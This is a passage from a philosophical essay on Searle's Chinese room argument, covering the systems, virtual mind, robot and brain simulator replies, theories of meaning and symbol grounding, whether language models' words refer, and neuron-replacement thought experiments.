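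The kidnapped man does nothing while the program runs in his head, but the man who has memorized the rulebook carries out every step himself, deliberately and with full attention. This difference does help Searle, because it may seem that such a man would notice everything that happened. But the delegates in Dneprov's story also did the steps themselves, and together they translated a sentence without knowing it. A single man who did all 1,400 jobs in turn, with full attention, would know each step and still not know what the steps added up to, so his report is a poor guide to whether they added up to understanding.

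### The virtual mind reply

If something in the man other than the man himself understands Chinese, it may be more natural to call it a second mind than a part of the first. Block and Cole both compared the case to multiple personality. Two people would share one head, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese, and the English speaker could sincerely say that he didn't understand a word of Chinese.

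Supporters of the virtual mind reply develop this idea by saying that running a program may create a new mind, distinct from the operator, the hardware and even the system as a whole. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested a version of this reply when Searle's paper appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The philosopher John Haugeland later argued along the same lines that Searle, by following the rules, imagines himself implementing another mind, and that we have no reason to expect someone who implements a mind to have its thoughts.

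The usual comparison is with video games. A console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese alongside another who is stupid and speaks only English. The console isn't both clever and stupid, because these traits belong to the characters, which are distinct from the console.

Cole's own argument starts from the range of questions in a real conversation. Schank's program answered a few questions about a customer in a restaurant, but a judge in a Turing test can ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The operator returns answers in Chinese, but they don't describe his own height or breakfast. His memories, opinions and personality don't affect them, except that he is diligent enough to look up the rules. Cole argues that if someone understands the questions, it is someone with a different life from the operator's.

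Cole then supposes that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. When a judge asks in Chinese about the respondent's childhood, the respondent describes growing up in Chengdu and says she has never learned any Korean. When a judge asks the same thing in Korean, the respondent describes a childhood in Busan and says he knows no Chinese. If these answers come from real understanding, one respondent knows Korean and the other doesn't, so there must be two minds. Cole concludes that neither mind is the operator or the system. Strictly, it follows only that the two minds can't both be the system, but it would be arbitrary to pick one over the other.

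This argument is ingenious, but it identifies only who would understand if anyone did. It also relies on what the two respondents say, although whether their words express anything is the point in dispute. A bilingual novelist can write one narrator who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only Korean, and nobody thinks the novelist has created two minds. The video game characters are weak evidence for the same reason. They are distinct from the console, but the clever one doesn't literally understand Chinese.

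The systems reply is stronger as an objection to Searle. Tim Maudlin discussed it in a 1989 paper that was mainly about whether an imaginary computer made of water buckets could be conscious. He said Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist at the same time in the same physical system. David Chalmers made a similar point in 1996. He called the operator a "demon" who merely keeps the causal process going, and thought the organization behind the Chinese answers was quite distinct from the organization behind the demon's own experiences. If they are right, the operator's experience is evidence about only one of the minds that might be present.

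### Doubts about the second mind

In *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad held that Searle's argument succeeded against the systems reply, which he called "uncritical hand-waving". He compared the reply to the claim that more complexity or speed will somehow add up to understanding. Apart from the man, the system consists of symbols, chalk, a blackboard and the walls of the room, and Harnad asked how these could understand anything. He was equally critical of the virtual mind reply when he debated it with Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis in 1992.

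Harnad is right to ask for a reason to think the whole system understands, and the people he criticizes have often failed to give one. But listing the system's parts settles very little. A list of what is in a skull would make understanding seem just as unlikely, and supporters of the systems reply attribute understanding to the running process, not to objects like the chalk. Harnad allowed that some of the intuitions behind the reply might return in a more explicit and defensible form.

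The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected in 2002 that the second mind is too hard to believe in. He imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He found it very implausible that a person carrying out such a procedure would have a disembodied understanding associated with him, "whose presence does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". Penrose already believed, for separate mathematical reasons, that no computation could account for consciousness.

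Most people probably share Penrose's reaction to the example. But supporters of the virtual mind reply predict that the operator would notice nothing, so his noticing nothing can't count against them. Penrose's word "disembodied" is also a little unfair, because the second mind would depend on the physical process as much as anyone's mind depends on a brain, and would stop if the operators stopped working.

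In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Olson (2019) raises a difficulty that is harder to dismiss, which is that any thought needs a thinker. When programming a computer produces thought, the thinker could be the computer, a part of it, the program or some further thing. Olson says that almost nobody has discussed which it is, and that a satisfying answer is hard to find. Supporters of the virtual mind reply have ruled out the most obvious candidate, the physical machine. The program seems a poor substitute, because it is an abstract set of instructions that exists even when nothing is running it. They can say that the thinker is whatever the running program brings into being, but this names the thinker without explaining what it is. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person is an animal, a brain or something else, and nobody concludes that people don't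 think. But we already know that human thinkers exist, and the virtual thinker is still a hypothesis.

### What follows about strong AI

To refute strong AI, Searle needs a case in which the right program runs and no understanding results, but his story shows only that the man doesn't understand. This is enough if strong AI claims that whatever carries out the program comes to understand Chinese, because the man who has memorized the rulebook carries it out and doesn't understand. Supporters of the virtual mind reply avoid the refutation by changing the claim to say that running the program creates an understander, and they leave open who or what that is.

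The revised claim is legitimate, since its supporters still hold that the right program is sufficient for understanding, but it is harder to test. People could check the original claim by asking the man whether he understands Chinese. The most obvious way to check for a second mind is to talk to it in Chinese, but Searle will not accept its answers as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results.

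In 2009, the philosopher Michael Shaffer agreed that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but argued that a version about possibility succeeds because in some possible worlds understanding emerges from sufficiently complex symbol manipulation. Searle would deny that such worlds exist. Without an independent reason to believe in them, Shaffer's version seems to beg the question too.

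The systems reply and the later virtual mind reply show that Searle's conclusion does not follow from the man's failure to understand Chinese, but they give no reason to think that anything in the room understands it. Searle also argues that symbols handled only by their shape mean nothing to whatever handles them. If that is true, it applies to the man, the room and any virtual mind.

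## Whether symbols handled by rules can have meaning

In 1984 Searle turned the idea behind the Chinese room into a short argument that mentions neither a man nor a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it roughly like this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
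4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

Few people in the dispute deny that people's thoughts have content. The Chinese room supports the premise that syntax alone is not enough for meaning, because the operator has all the rules for manipulating the characters and still doesn't know what they mean.

Formal logic illustrates Searle's point. A logician who invents an artificial language lists the symbols and the rules for combining them, and says separately what the symbols stand for. A rule that allows the step from "P and Q" to "P" works whether P means that it is raining, that the hamburger is burnt, or nothing at all. In 1989 Searle wrote that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them".

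Georges Rey answers that the symbols in a computation usually do have meanings, even though the program's rules don't refer to them. Similarly, a vending machine recognizes coins only by size and weight, but the coins still have monetary value. So even if programs are "purely formal", in the sense that their rules respond only to the shapes of symbols, it doesn't follow that the symbols are meaningless. Searle could reply that coins have value only because people give it to them, and that the same is true of the meanings of a computer's symbols. But this reply relies on the claim that syntax is never enough for meaning, which doesn't follow from programs being purely formal.

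### Recipes and running programs

David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument in 1996 by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument fails because a recipe isn't itself crumbly, but a cook who follows it produces a cake that is. Dennett similarly noted that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. A running program is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages, so Searle's premise that programs are purely formal doesn't fully describe it.

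The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a computer may not need to get from syntax to semantics. The operator in the Chinese room recognizes shapes and applies rules to them, but nothing inside a computer does this. Its transistors change state, and people call some of the voltages ones and zeros for convenience. They could also describe a toaster as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, or zeros as ones, but nobody is puzzled about how a toaster gets from those symbols to toast.

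Searle had already answered this in 1980, when he wrote that a program's formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the program's next stage when the machine is running. Anything else the machine can do depends on what it is made of, and the same program could always run on material that can't do it.

This exposes a weakness in the parody, because a recipe specifies its ingredients. A cook who follows a cake recipe but replaces the flour with chopped rubber won't make a cake. Supporters of strong AI say that the ingredients don't matter as long as the steps are right. For that to be true, minds must be less like cakes and more like chess, which people can play with wooden pieces or bottle tops, or by post. Dennett thought minds were like that. He said that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", although he thought it unlikely in practice that anything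 but an organic brain could run the right programs. Chalmers's parody shows that Searle can't reach his conclusion just from the fact that programs are formal, but it gives no reason to think that meaning is as independent of material as chess is.

### Whether a wall can run a word processor

In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation is not a feature of the physical world. A voltage counts as a "1" only because somebody treats it as one, and "you can assign a computational interpretation to anything". He claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the formal structure of WordStar, an early word processor. If he was right, the claim that the brain runs a program has no clear sense, because whether anything runs a program depends on how an observer interprets it.

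To see how a wall could run WordStar, suppose someone types "cat" in the program on a computer while a friend writes down every state the machine goes through. The friend then pairs these states, in order, with the same number of successive states of the wall, and by this pairing the wall has run WordStar too.

Chalmers and Block both reply to Searle that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone into the right states for inputs it never received. If the typist had pressed "r" instead of "t", the computer would have shown "car", but the wall would have done exactly what it did anyway. The friend's list has no entry for "r", and the code that turns digestion into answers about hamburgers has the same fault. John Haugeland adds that symbols have to be things a system can reliably write and later read back, which rules out chance patterns in a wall.

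Searle also pointed out that physics doesn't define terms like "logical 1". Rey replied that this doesn't make what those terms describe depend on an observer, since physics doesn't define "kidney" either, and people had kidneys before anyone observed them.

It seems right that a system implements a program only if it would also have responded as the program specifies to other inputs, which makes implementation a matter of fact. This requirement weakens Searle's case less than one might expect, because the Chinese room argument never depended on his claim that a wall could implement a program. The operator in the room would have given a different answer to a different question, so he does run the program, yet he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

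### Two theories of what "hamburger" means

Whether syntax can be enough for meaning depends on what gives a symbol its meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol gets its meaning from its role among other symbols in the same system. The word "hamburger" is linked to "beef", "bun", "grill" and "eat", and someone who has the concept will infer "he probably didn't eat it" from "it was burnt to a crisp". William Rapaport has long defended a view of this kind, which he calls "syntactic semantics". He thinks that understanding a Chinese word consists in linking it to concepts, which are themselves syntax. If he is right, enough syntax of the right kind is semantics, and Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics is false.

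None of the four rules in the half-page rulebook for the hamburger stories uses 汉堡, the two characters for "hamburger". The operator looks only for 焦 or 香, and would give the same answers about a burnt pancake. On this theory, 汉堡 has no role in the program and so no meaning. A supporter of the theory can agree with Searle about a program this small but disagree about one that connects 汉堡 with thousands of other expressions.

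A network of symbols can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose someone exchanged the words "left" and "right" in everything ever written in English. All the links between words would survive. We would read that most people write with their left hands and that the heart lies slightly to the right, but no sentence would contradict any other, and a reader who had only the text could never discover the exchange. To find out which word is which, the reader would have to look at something outside the text, such as a hand. "Hamburger" has more distinctive links than "left", but these too are only links to other words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) finds that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by the inferences a word allows, needs some interaction with the world. People have to be able to say "this is a cat" because they see one, and to act on what they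 hear.

Causal theories start from this connection with things. According to philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, an inner state means *hamburger* if, roughly, hamburgers activate it and the system then uses it to guide what it does. Nobody has to interpret the state for it to have this meaning, just as a photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for someone else.

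Causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. If a rubber hamburger also switches the state on, perhaps the state means *hamburger or rubber hamburger*, and then it was never wrong. The usual solution appeals to history. Learning or natural selection gave the state the job of detecting real hamburgers, so it is wrong when a rubber one switches it on. Dretske considered this history essential. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, since people do the adding with them, and he held that a machine without the right history has only counterfeit thoughts, just as a perfect forgery isn't money. But his theory seems to allow a machine to acquire the right history by learning.

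If a causal theory of meaning is correct, Searle's premise is true, because shuffling characters can't connect them with hamburgers. Strong AI then fails, since the program alone isn't enough. But this conclusion matters less than it seems to, because a computer with the right connections to the world could still mean something by its symbols.

Searle accepts neither theory. He ties genuine intentionality to consciousness, and thinks that a computer's symbols, like the words of a printed sentence, have meaning only because people give it to them.

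### The robot reply

Some of Searle's earliest critics, whom he placed at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot. It would have a television camera, arms and legs, and it would walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They believed that such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand. Searle remarks that the critics concede that thinking is more than formal symbol manipulation, because their proposal adds causal relations with the outside world.

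Searle then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. Suppose the robot is standing in front of a hamburger. Searle receives a slip, looks up its shapes and hands out another slip, and the robot's arm picks up the hamburger. He has learned nothing about hamburgers and doesn't even know there is an arm. The camera has only given him more symbols to match, and he concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only as its wiring and program make it move.

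In his 1980 commentary, Fodor granted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had tested only one kind of link between symbols and the world, one that runs through a little man in the robot's head, and had inferred from its failure that no link would work. Fodor is right that this conclusion doesn't follow, though he admitted that nobody yet knew what the right links were.

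Fodor still had to explain why the man breaks the link. The man does what a chip would have done, with the same result, so it is hard to see why the symbols would keep their meaning with a chip but lose it with him. In a later exchange with Searle, Fodor answered that in a genuine implementation each symbol must directly cause what follows, with nobody in between, so the man isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms he had received. It does look desperate, since Turing's wartime computers were people who ran programs by hand.

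A supporter of the causal theory could do better by letting Searle put a man in the robot's head and denying that the man's ignorance matters. A telegraph clerk can pass on a coded message without understanding it, and the message still has its meaning. The robot's symbols might likewise stand for hamburgers whether or not the man knows it. Searle would object that the sender and recipient understand the clerk's message, whereas nobody understands the robot's symbols. But this is an objection to the causal theory itself, and it doesn't depend on the man in the robot's head.

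### The symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, who had defended Searle against the systems reply, turned the question into a research problem in 1990 by asking how the symbols in a machine could have meaning in themselves and not just for the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his main example, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up 汉堡 leads to a row of other characters, and looking those up leads to more. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because the learner keeps moving from symbol to symbol without reaching what any of them means.

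Only some words need their own connection to the world. Someone who can already recognize bread, beef and cooking could learn "hamburger" from a definition, but definitions are useful only to someone who already knows some words in another way. Harnad proposed to connect these basic words to two kinds of inner representation that are not symbols. Iconic representations preserve something of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical representations record the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. He expected neural networks to learn these features and a conventional symbol system to do the rest. Unlike Searle, he thought the problem had a solution, and he criticized only AI built from explicit symbols and rules.

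Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that Harnad's solution works. It connects symbols to sensory representations, but these are also inside the machine, and something must still explain why they are about hamburgers. Researchers also use the word "grounding" for a word's links to other words, for the common ground between two people in a conversation, and for a program's links to a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that all of these connect one representation to another. They look instead for a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, which they call referential grounding. Their objection to Harnad closely resembles Searle's remark about the camera, though they are much more optimistic about machines than Searle was.

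### The octopus and the coconut

Language models have brought the problem back in a new form. A model turns each word or part of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the model's calculations to make it better at predicting what comes next in a text, so nobody has to write a rulebook by hand. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. But a model trained only on text still seems to be on Harnad's merry-go-round, with numbers in place of symbols.

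The present debate began with a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself, and it can send sensible messages about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

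Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and they argue that nobody could learn this relation from the expressions alone. Unlike Searle, they also predicted that the octopus in their story would give itself away when a castaway asked about unfamiliar objects, for example how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the language models of 2023 already gave plausible answers to such questions, so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Without the prediction, the story is close to the Chinese room, except that the octopus has to work out the rules for itself.

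Like the operator, the octopus could not pick out a hamburger from a row of dishes. If someone showed it a pile of objects and asked for the coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help.

### Meaning from the company words keep

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that most words don't get their meaning from the things they refer to. Nobody can point at justice, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. Their best example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants might make theirs out of scent. We would still recognize these as stamps because of how they are used: people buy them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, the word gets its meaning from its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and a language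 model can learn such links from text.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but "water" had meaning even before people knew that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn so much from text. People's concepts help to produce text, so the text contains evidence of those concepts, just as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. In one experiment they cite, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 some color words with their computer codes, each made of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other color words, so it had apparently learned from text how colors relate to one another.

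Although the model could learn from text that red is closer to orange than to green, it needed the examples to learn where red belongs among the codes, much as the reader of the altered English needs to look at a hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a match between two structures is not enough for reference, because such matches are trivially easy to find. Searle could match his wall to WordStar for the same reason.

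The stamp example shows that knowing a word's meaning takes more than knowing what it refers to. It doesn't show that a whole language could have meaning with no connection to anything outside it. The people who understand "postage stamp" through "letter" and "payment" have handled letters and paid for things.

### Meaning from the history of words

Another reply relies on where the text came from. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class and sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

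Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen say that "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke got the word from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Luke's beliefs can't explain this, because he has read only one sentence about Peano and it was wrong. If his beliefs determined the reference, "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Putnam pointed out that he himself could likewise use "elm" and "beech" for the right trees without being able to tell them apart, because speakers leave that to experts.

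A language model gets its words in the same way. Its training data are sentences that people wrote about things, unlike the ants' tracks, which are only shapes. The history of those sentences may be enough to make the model's own words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and perhaps on whether it has at least an implicit intention to use words as that community does.

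To make the idea more plausible, they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", most people will think he means it. But we may take his words seriously because he is a human being with a body and presumably a strong wish to leave, whereas a model resembles him only in being limited to text.

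If this view of reference is right, it also applies to the Chinese room. The characters 汉堡 have a history that leads back through Chinese speakers to hamburgers, so they refer to hamburgers even when the operator copies them without understanding. Some symbols would then have meaning even though the person handling them goes only by their shape. But a photocopy of a Chinese menu is about food for the same reason, and nobody thinks the photocopier has a mind. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. Searle could accept everything they say about the words and reply that the meaning is borrowed from human speakers.

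Coelho Mollo and Millière aim to show that a model's representations can have meaning that does not depend on its readers, but they do not claim that the model understands anything. They begin by comparing how people and models get information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it, and a model gets information about the world from its training text in a similar way.

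Coelho Mollo and Millière also need to show that the model is capable of error. Predicting the next word doesn't provide this, since a model can correctly predict the end of a false sentence. They therefore point to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the training process adjusts the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. They conclude that the language model now has the function of saying true things about the world, so it misrepresents the world when it says something false.

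This is an ingenious use of the causal theory, but human judges can reward only what they *believe* is true. If they share a misconception, training will reinforce it, so we could just as well say that the model's function is to produce answers that people approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a function doesn't have to work reliably. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and their alarm still has the function of detecting predators. But an animal that fails to detect a predator gets eaten whatever anyone believes, while training doesn't penalize a false answer that all the judges believe.

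### Whether words need a speaker who means them

Even if text can connect words with things, it may not settle which thing a word stands for on a given occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention decided what "bat" meant, even though nobody around her recognized that intention.

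Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that speakers' intentions help determine the meaning of all words, not only ambiguous ones. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which. They hold that language models have no such intentions and conclude that a model's sentences, strictly speaking, mean nothing, although people can still learn true things from them.

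Much depends on whether models lack the intentions in question. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and then "Open it gently and it will fly out." The second sentence is about the animal, and whatever in the model produced it might also determine what "bat" meant in the first. Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that if a model's words come from inner states with the right conceptual roles, the model has the corresponding intentions, at least in one sense of the word. Researchers can investigate whether a model has such states.

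Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no such investigation could settle the matter, because meaning belongs to a practice in which people challenge one another's statements, give reasons and face the consequences of being wrong. In Fenoglio's view, only the human does any of this when someone talks to a language model. A better model, or one with a body, wouldn't change this, because the model lacks a position among other speakers rather than an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

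This may be a good account of who is responsible for what a chatbot says, but it sets a demanding standard for meaning. A toddler who points at a plate and says "hamburger" has said what is on the plate without making any commitment that anyone would enforce. Mandelkern and Linzen sensibly warn against holding machines to standards that we don't apply to children.

### Models with cameras and arms

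Many current models are no longer in the octopus's position. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) uses "large language model" (LLM) for systems that may process images as well as text, and it also covers models that combine vision and language with action. A model can learn from captioned images, so that a picture of a coconut and the word "coconut" get similar vectors. Such a model can find the coconut in a photograph, and if it controls a robot arm, it may be able to fetch it. A machine that does this no longer has the octopus's gap in ability.

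Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine that millions of people have an implant that records everything they perceive and every movement they make from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings until it can predict the next few seconds of any of them. The network would have richer links between words, sights and movements than any existing model, but like a text model, it would still be predicting the next item in data that came from other people's dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that recordings and text differ only in how much information about the world they contain.

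A robot that learns while it works is in a better position than that network, because its own actions change what its camera shows. If it reaches for a hamburger and misses, the hamburger is still on the plate in the next image, regardless of what any human judge believes. This meets almost all the demands of the causal theory's supporters. The robot's inner state is linked to hamburgers, the robot uses that state to guide its arm, and it can see from the plate when it has missed.

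Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies to such a robot. The camera image enters the network as numbers, and in principle a man could do the arithmetic by hand without learning that the numbers had anything to do with food. Dennett objects that Searle confuses the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of meaning can't. If Dennett is right, the robot's symbols could be about the hamburger although nothing inside the robot is aware of it. Searle would still call that borrowed meaning. Harnad, who wanted machines to connect their symbols with the world, has moved closer to Searle on this. In 2012 he argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding what it says.

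## Whether the organisation of a brain is enough for understanding

Some of Searle's early critics, at Berkeley and MIT, proposed changing a machine's internal processing rather than its inputs and outputs, which are what a camera and an arm change. They imagined a program that simulates a native Chinese speaker's brain while that person reads a story and answers questions about it. The program copies every nerve firing at every synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another. According to this brain simulator reply, the machine must understand the story, because if we deny that, we seem to have no reason left to say that the Chinese speaker understands it.

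Searle found this reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI. He had understood them to say that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, so people could study minds without knowing anything about brains. Schank had worked that way, but a functionalist doesn't have to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants. Clark thought a mind needs much finer organisation than that program had, at about the level of networks of neurons.

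### Water pipes

In his main answer, Searle has the man operate an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in his English rulebook which valves to open and close, and once he has turned the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone tempted to say that the man and the pipes understand it together, he replies that the man could learn the whole arrangement and do the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

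The water-pipe example relies on different evidence from the original Chinese room, where Searle could appeal to what the operator knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the man with the pipes only helps the system along, and that the claim that nothing there understands Chinese rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things. That intuition comes from ordinary plumbing, and nobody has seen plumbing on the scale of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and far more synapses. When the man instead simulates the pipes in his imagination, his report that he doesn't understand Chinese becomes relevant again, but the systems reply applies to it just as it did when he memorized the rulebook.

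In 2002, Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains can't understand anything, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle can answer that we know from our own case that brains understand. But then, as with Leibniz's mill, looking at the parts doesn't tell us whether the whole understands, and this is true of pipes as well as cells.

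### The population of China

Two years before Searle's paper, Block used a similar example in which the people of China play the part of neurons. Each citizen has a list of telephone numbers. Some citizens start by phoning everyone on their lists, and whoever gets a call then phones the people on their own list. Nobody has to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. China had fewer than a billion people in 1978, so each would have to stand in for about ninety neurons. Lawrence Davis had presented a related case at MIT in 1974, in which office workers with telephones operate a giant robot from inside.

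Block was arguing against functionalism about experience. If pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, then the nation as a whole is in pain when the calls go through, even if every citizen is comfortable. Most people find this hard to believe, but a functionalist can accept it, as Kurzweil does for a larger system. He says that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would, as a system, certainly know Chinese, and that nobody could rule out that the system was conscious.

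The example is weaker against functionalism about understanding. Suppose the calls copy the brain of an English speaker who has just read about the burnt hamburger, and a loudspeaker turns the last few calls into words. The nation can now say whether the man ate his hamburger, explain why he left without paying, and suggest what the waitress probably thought of him. It seems less odd that a telephone network should understand the story than that it should feel anything, because understanding a story has a lot to do with what one can infer from it and say about it. Block was among the first to press the systems reply against Searle, so he apparently didn't think his own example had settled the question of understanding.

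### Replacing neurons one at a time

These examples are probably persuasive partly because pipes and telephones look nothing like a head. In his 1980 commentary on Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn instead imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He objected that, on Searle's view, you would probably go on speaking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

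The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version includes Searle's operator. Suppose a disease disables one neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and surgeons install a tiny radio-controlled device beside it. When neighboring neurons stimulate the device, a light goes on in the Chinese room. The operator follows his instructions to set some switches, and the device releases the same chemicals that the neuron would have released. The patient behaves as before, and hardly anyone would say that he has stopped understanding Chinese. The disease then disables more neurons, and surgeons install a device for each, until the operator is running the whole brain. The patient's behavior still hasn't changed.

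If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one by one with artificial ones that preserved the pattern of firing, he would still order a hamburger as before, but if Searle is right, he would no longer understand what he was asking for. His understanding might vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, but no single neuron seems important enough for that. It might instead fade, so that halfway through he only half understood the word "hamburger", although he could still define it and use it to order one. Neither his behaviour nor his reports would reveal the loss, because both depend on the pattern of firing, which wouldn't have changed. A brain scan would show how many of his neurons were artificial, but not whether he still understood the word.

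In 1992 Searle described how such a loss might seem from the inside. The patient finds that he is going blind and tries to tell the doctors, but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object in front of him. It is hard to say where his attempt to speak takes place. If it took place in his neurons or their replacements, it would change their firing, which the thought experiment assumes stays the same.

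The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing them all leaves no heap. Similarly, a long series of replacements that each seem harmless could add up to a serious loss. But a heap visibly shrinks, while the patient's abilities stay exactly the same.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) says that Block thinks the neuron-replacement thought experiment begs the question. If experience depends on living cells, it will change as the cells are replaced, and the patient may not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Block is right that the thought experiment doesn't prove that the patient's mind survives. But it does show that Searle has to accept that understanding could disappear without the patient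 or anyone else being able to tell.

Other critics doubt that anyone could make the replacement parts. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that neurons also communicate by nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. Silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. A 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels found that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues from such facts that a brain with silicon parts would behave differently, so we'd have no reason to insist that its consciousness would stay the same.

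This is a reasonable doubt about the surgery, but it doesn't help Searle much. He grants that the water pipes give perfect answers in Chinese, but says they still understand nothing. If only living tissue can match what a brain does, then his example could never happen, and computers fail for a reason he didn't give.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers draws a general principle from cases like these. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it depends only on a system's functional organization, meaning how its parts affect one another. Being a game of chess is plausibly such a property, but being wet is not. A simulation with the right organization really has any property that is an organizational invariant. David Cole and Robert Foelber had already taken a similar idea further in 1984, with a story in which immaterial parts replace the neurons one by one and the mind continues.

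Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same conscious experiences. Suppose chips gradually replace a patient's neurons, and his experience fades as they take over. Halfway through, he looks at a bottle of ketchup, sees a faint pink, and sincerely says that it is bright red. Chalmers finds this implausible because the patient would be wrong about nearly everything he experienced, even though his reasoning was sound. Chalmers also imagines a switch that transfers control back and forth between part of the patient's brain and a silicon copy of it. If the copy produced different experiences, flipping the switch might make the ketchup change from red to blue for the patient, and he would notice nothing however closely he looked.

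These two arguments concern only consciousness. Whatever force they have comes from how strange it would be for an attentive person to be completely wrong about how things look to him. People are often wrong about what they understand, so a patient who falsely believes that he understands Chinese is less strange than one who falsely believes that he sees red. A functionalist can argue more directly that understanding is a set of abilities to infer, recall and explain, so the organisation that provides those abilities also provides understanding. Searle rejects this claim, and neuron replacement gives him no new reason to accept it.

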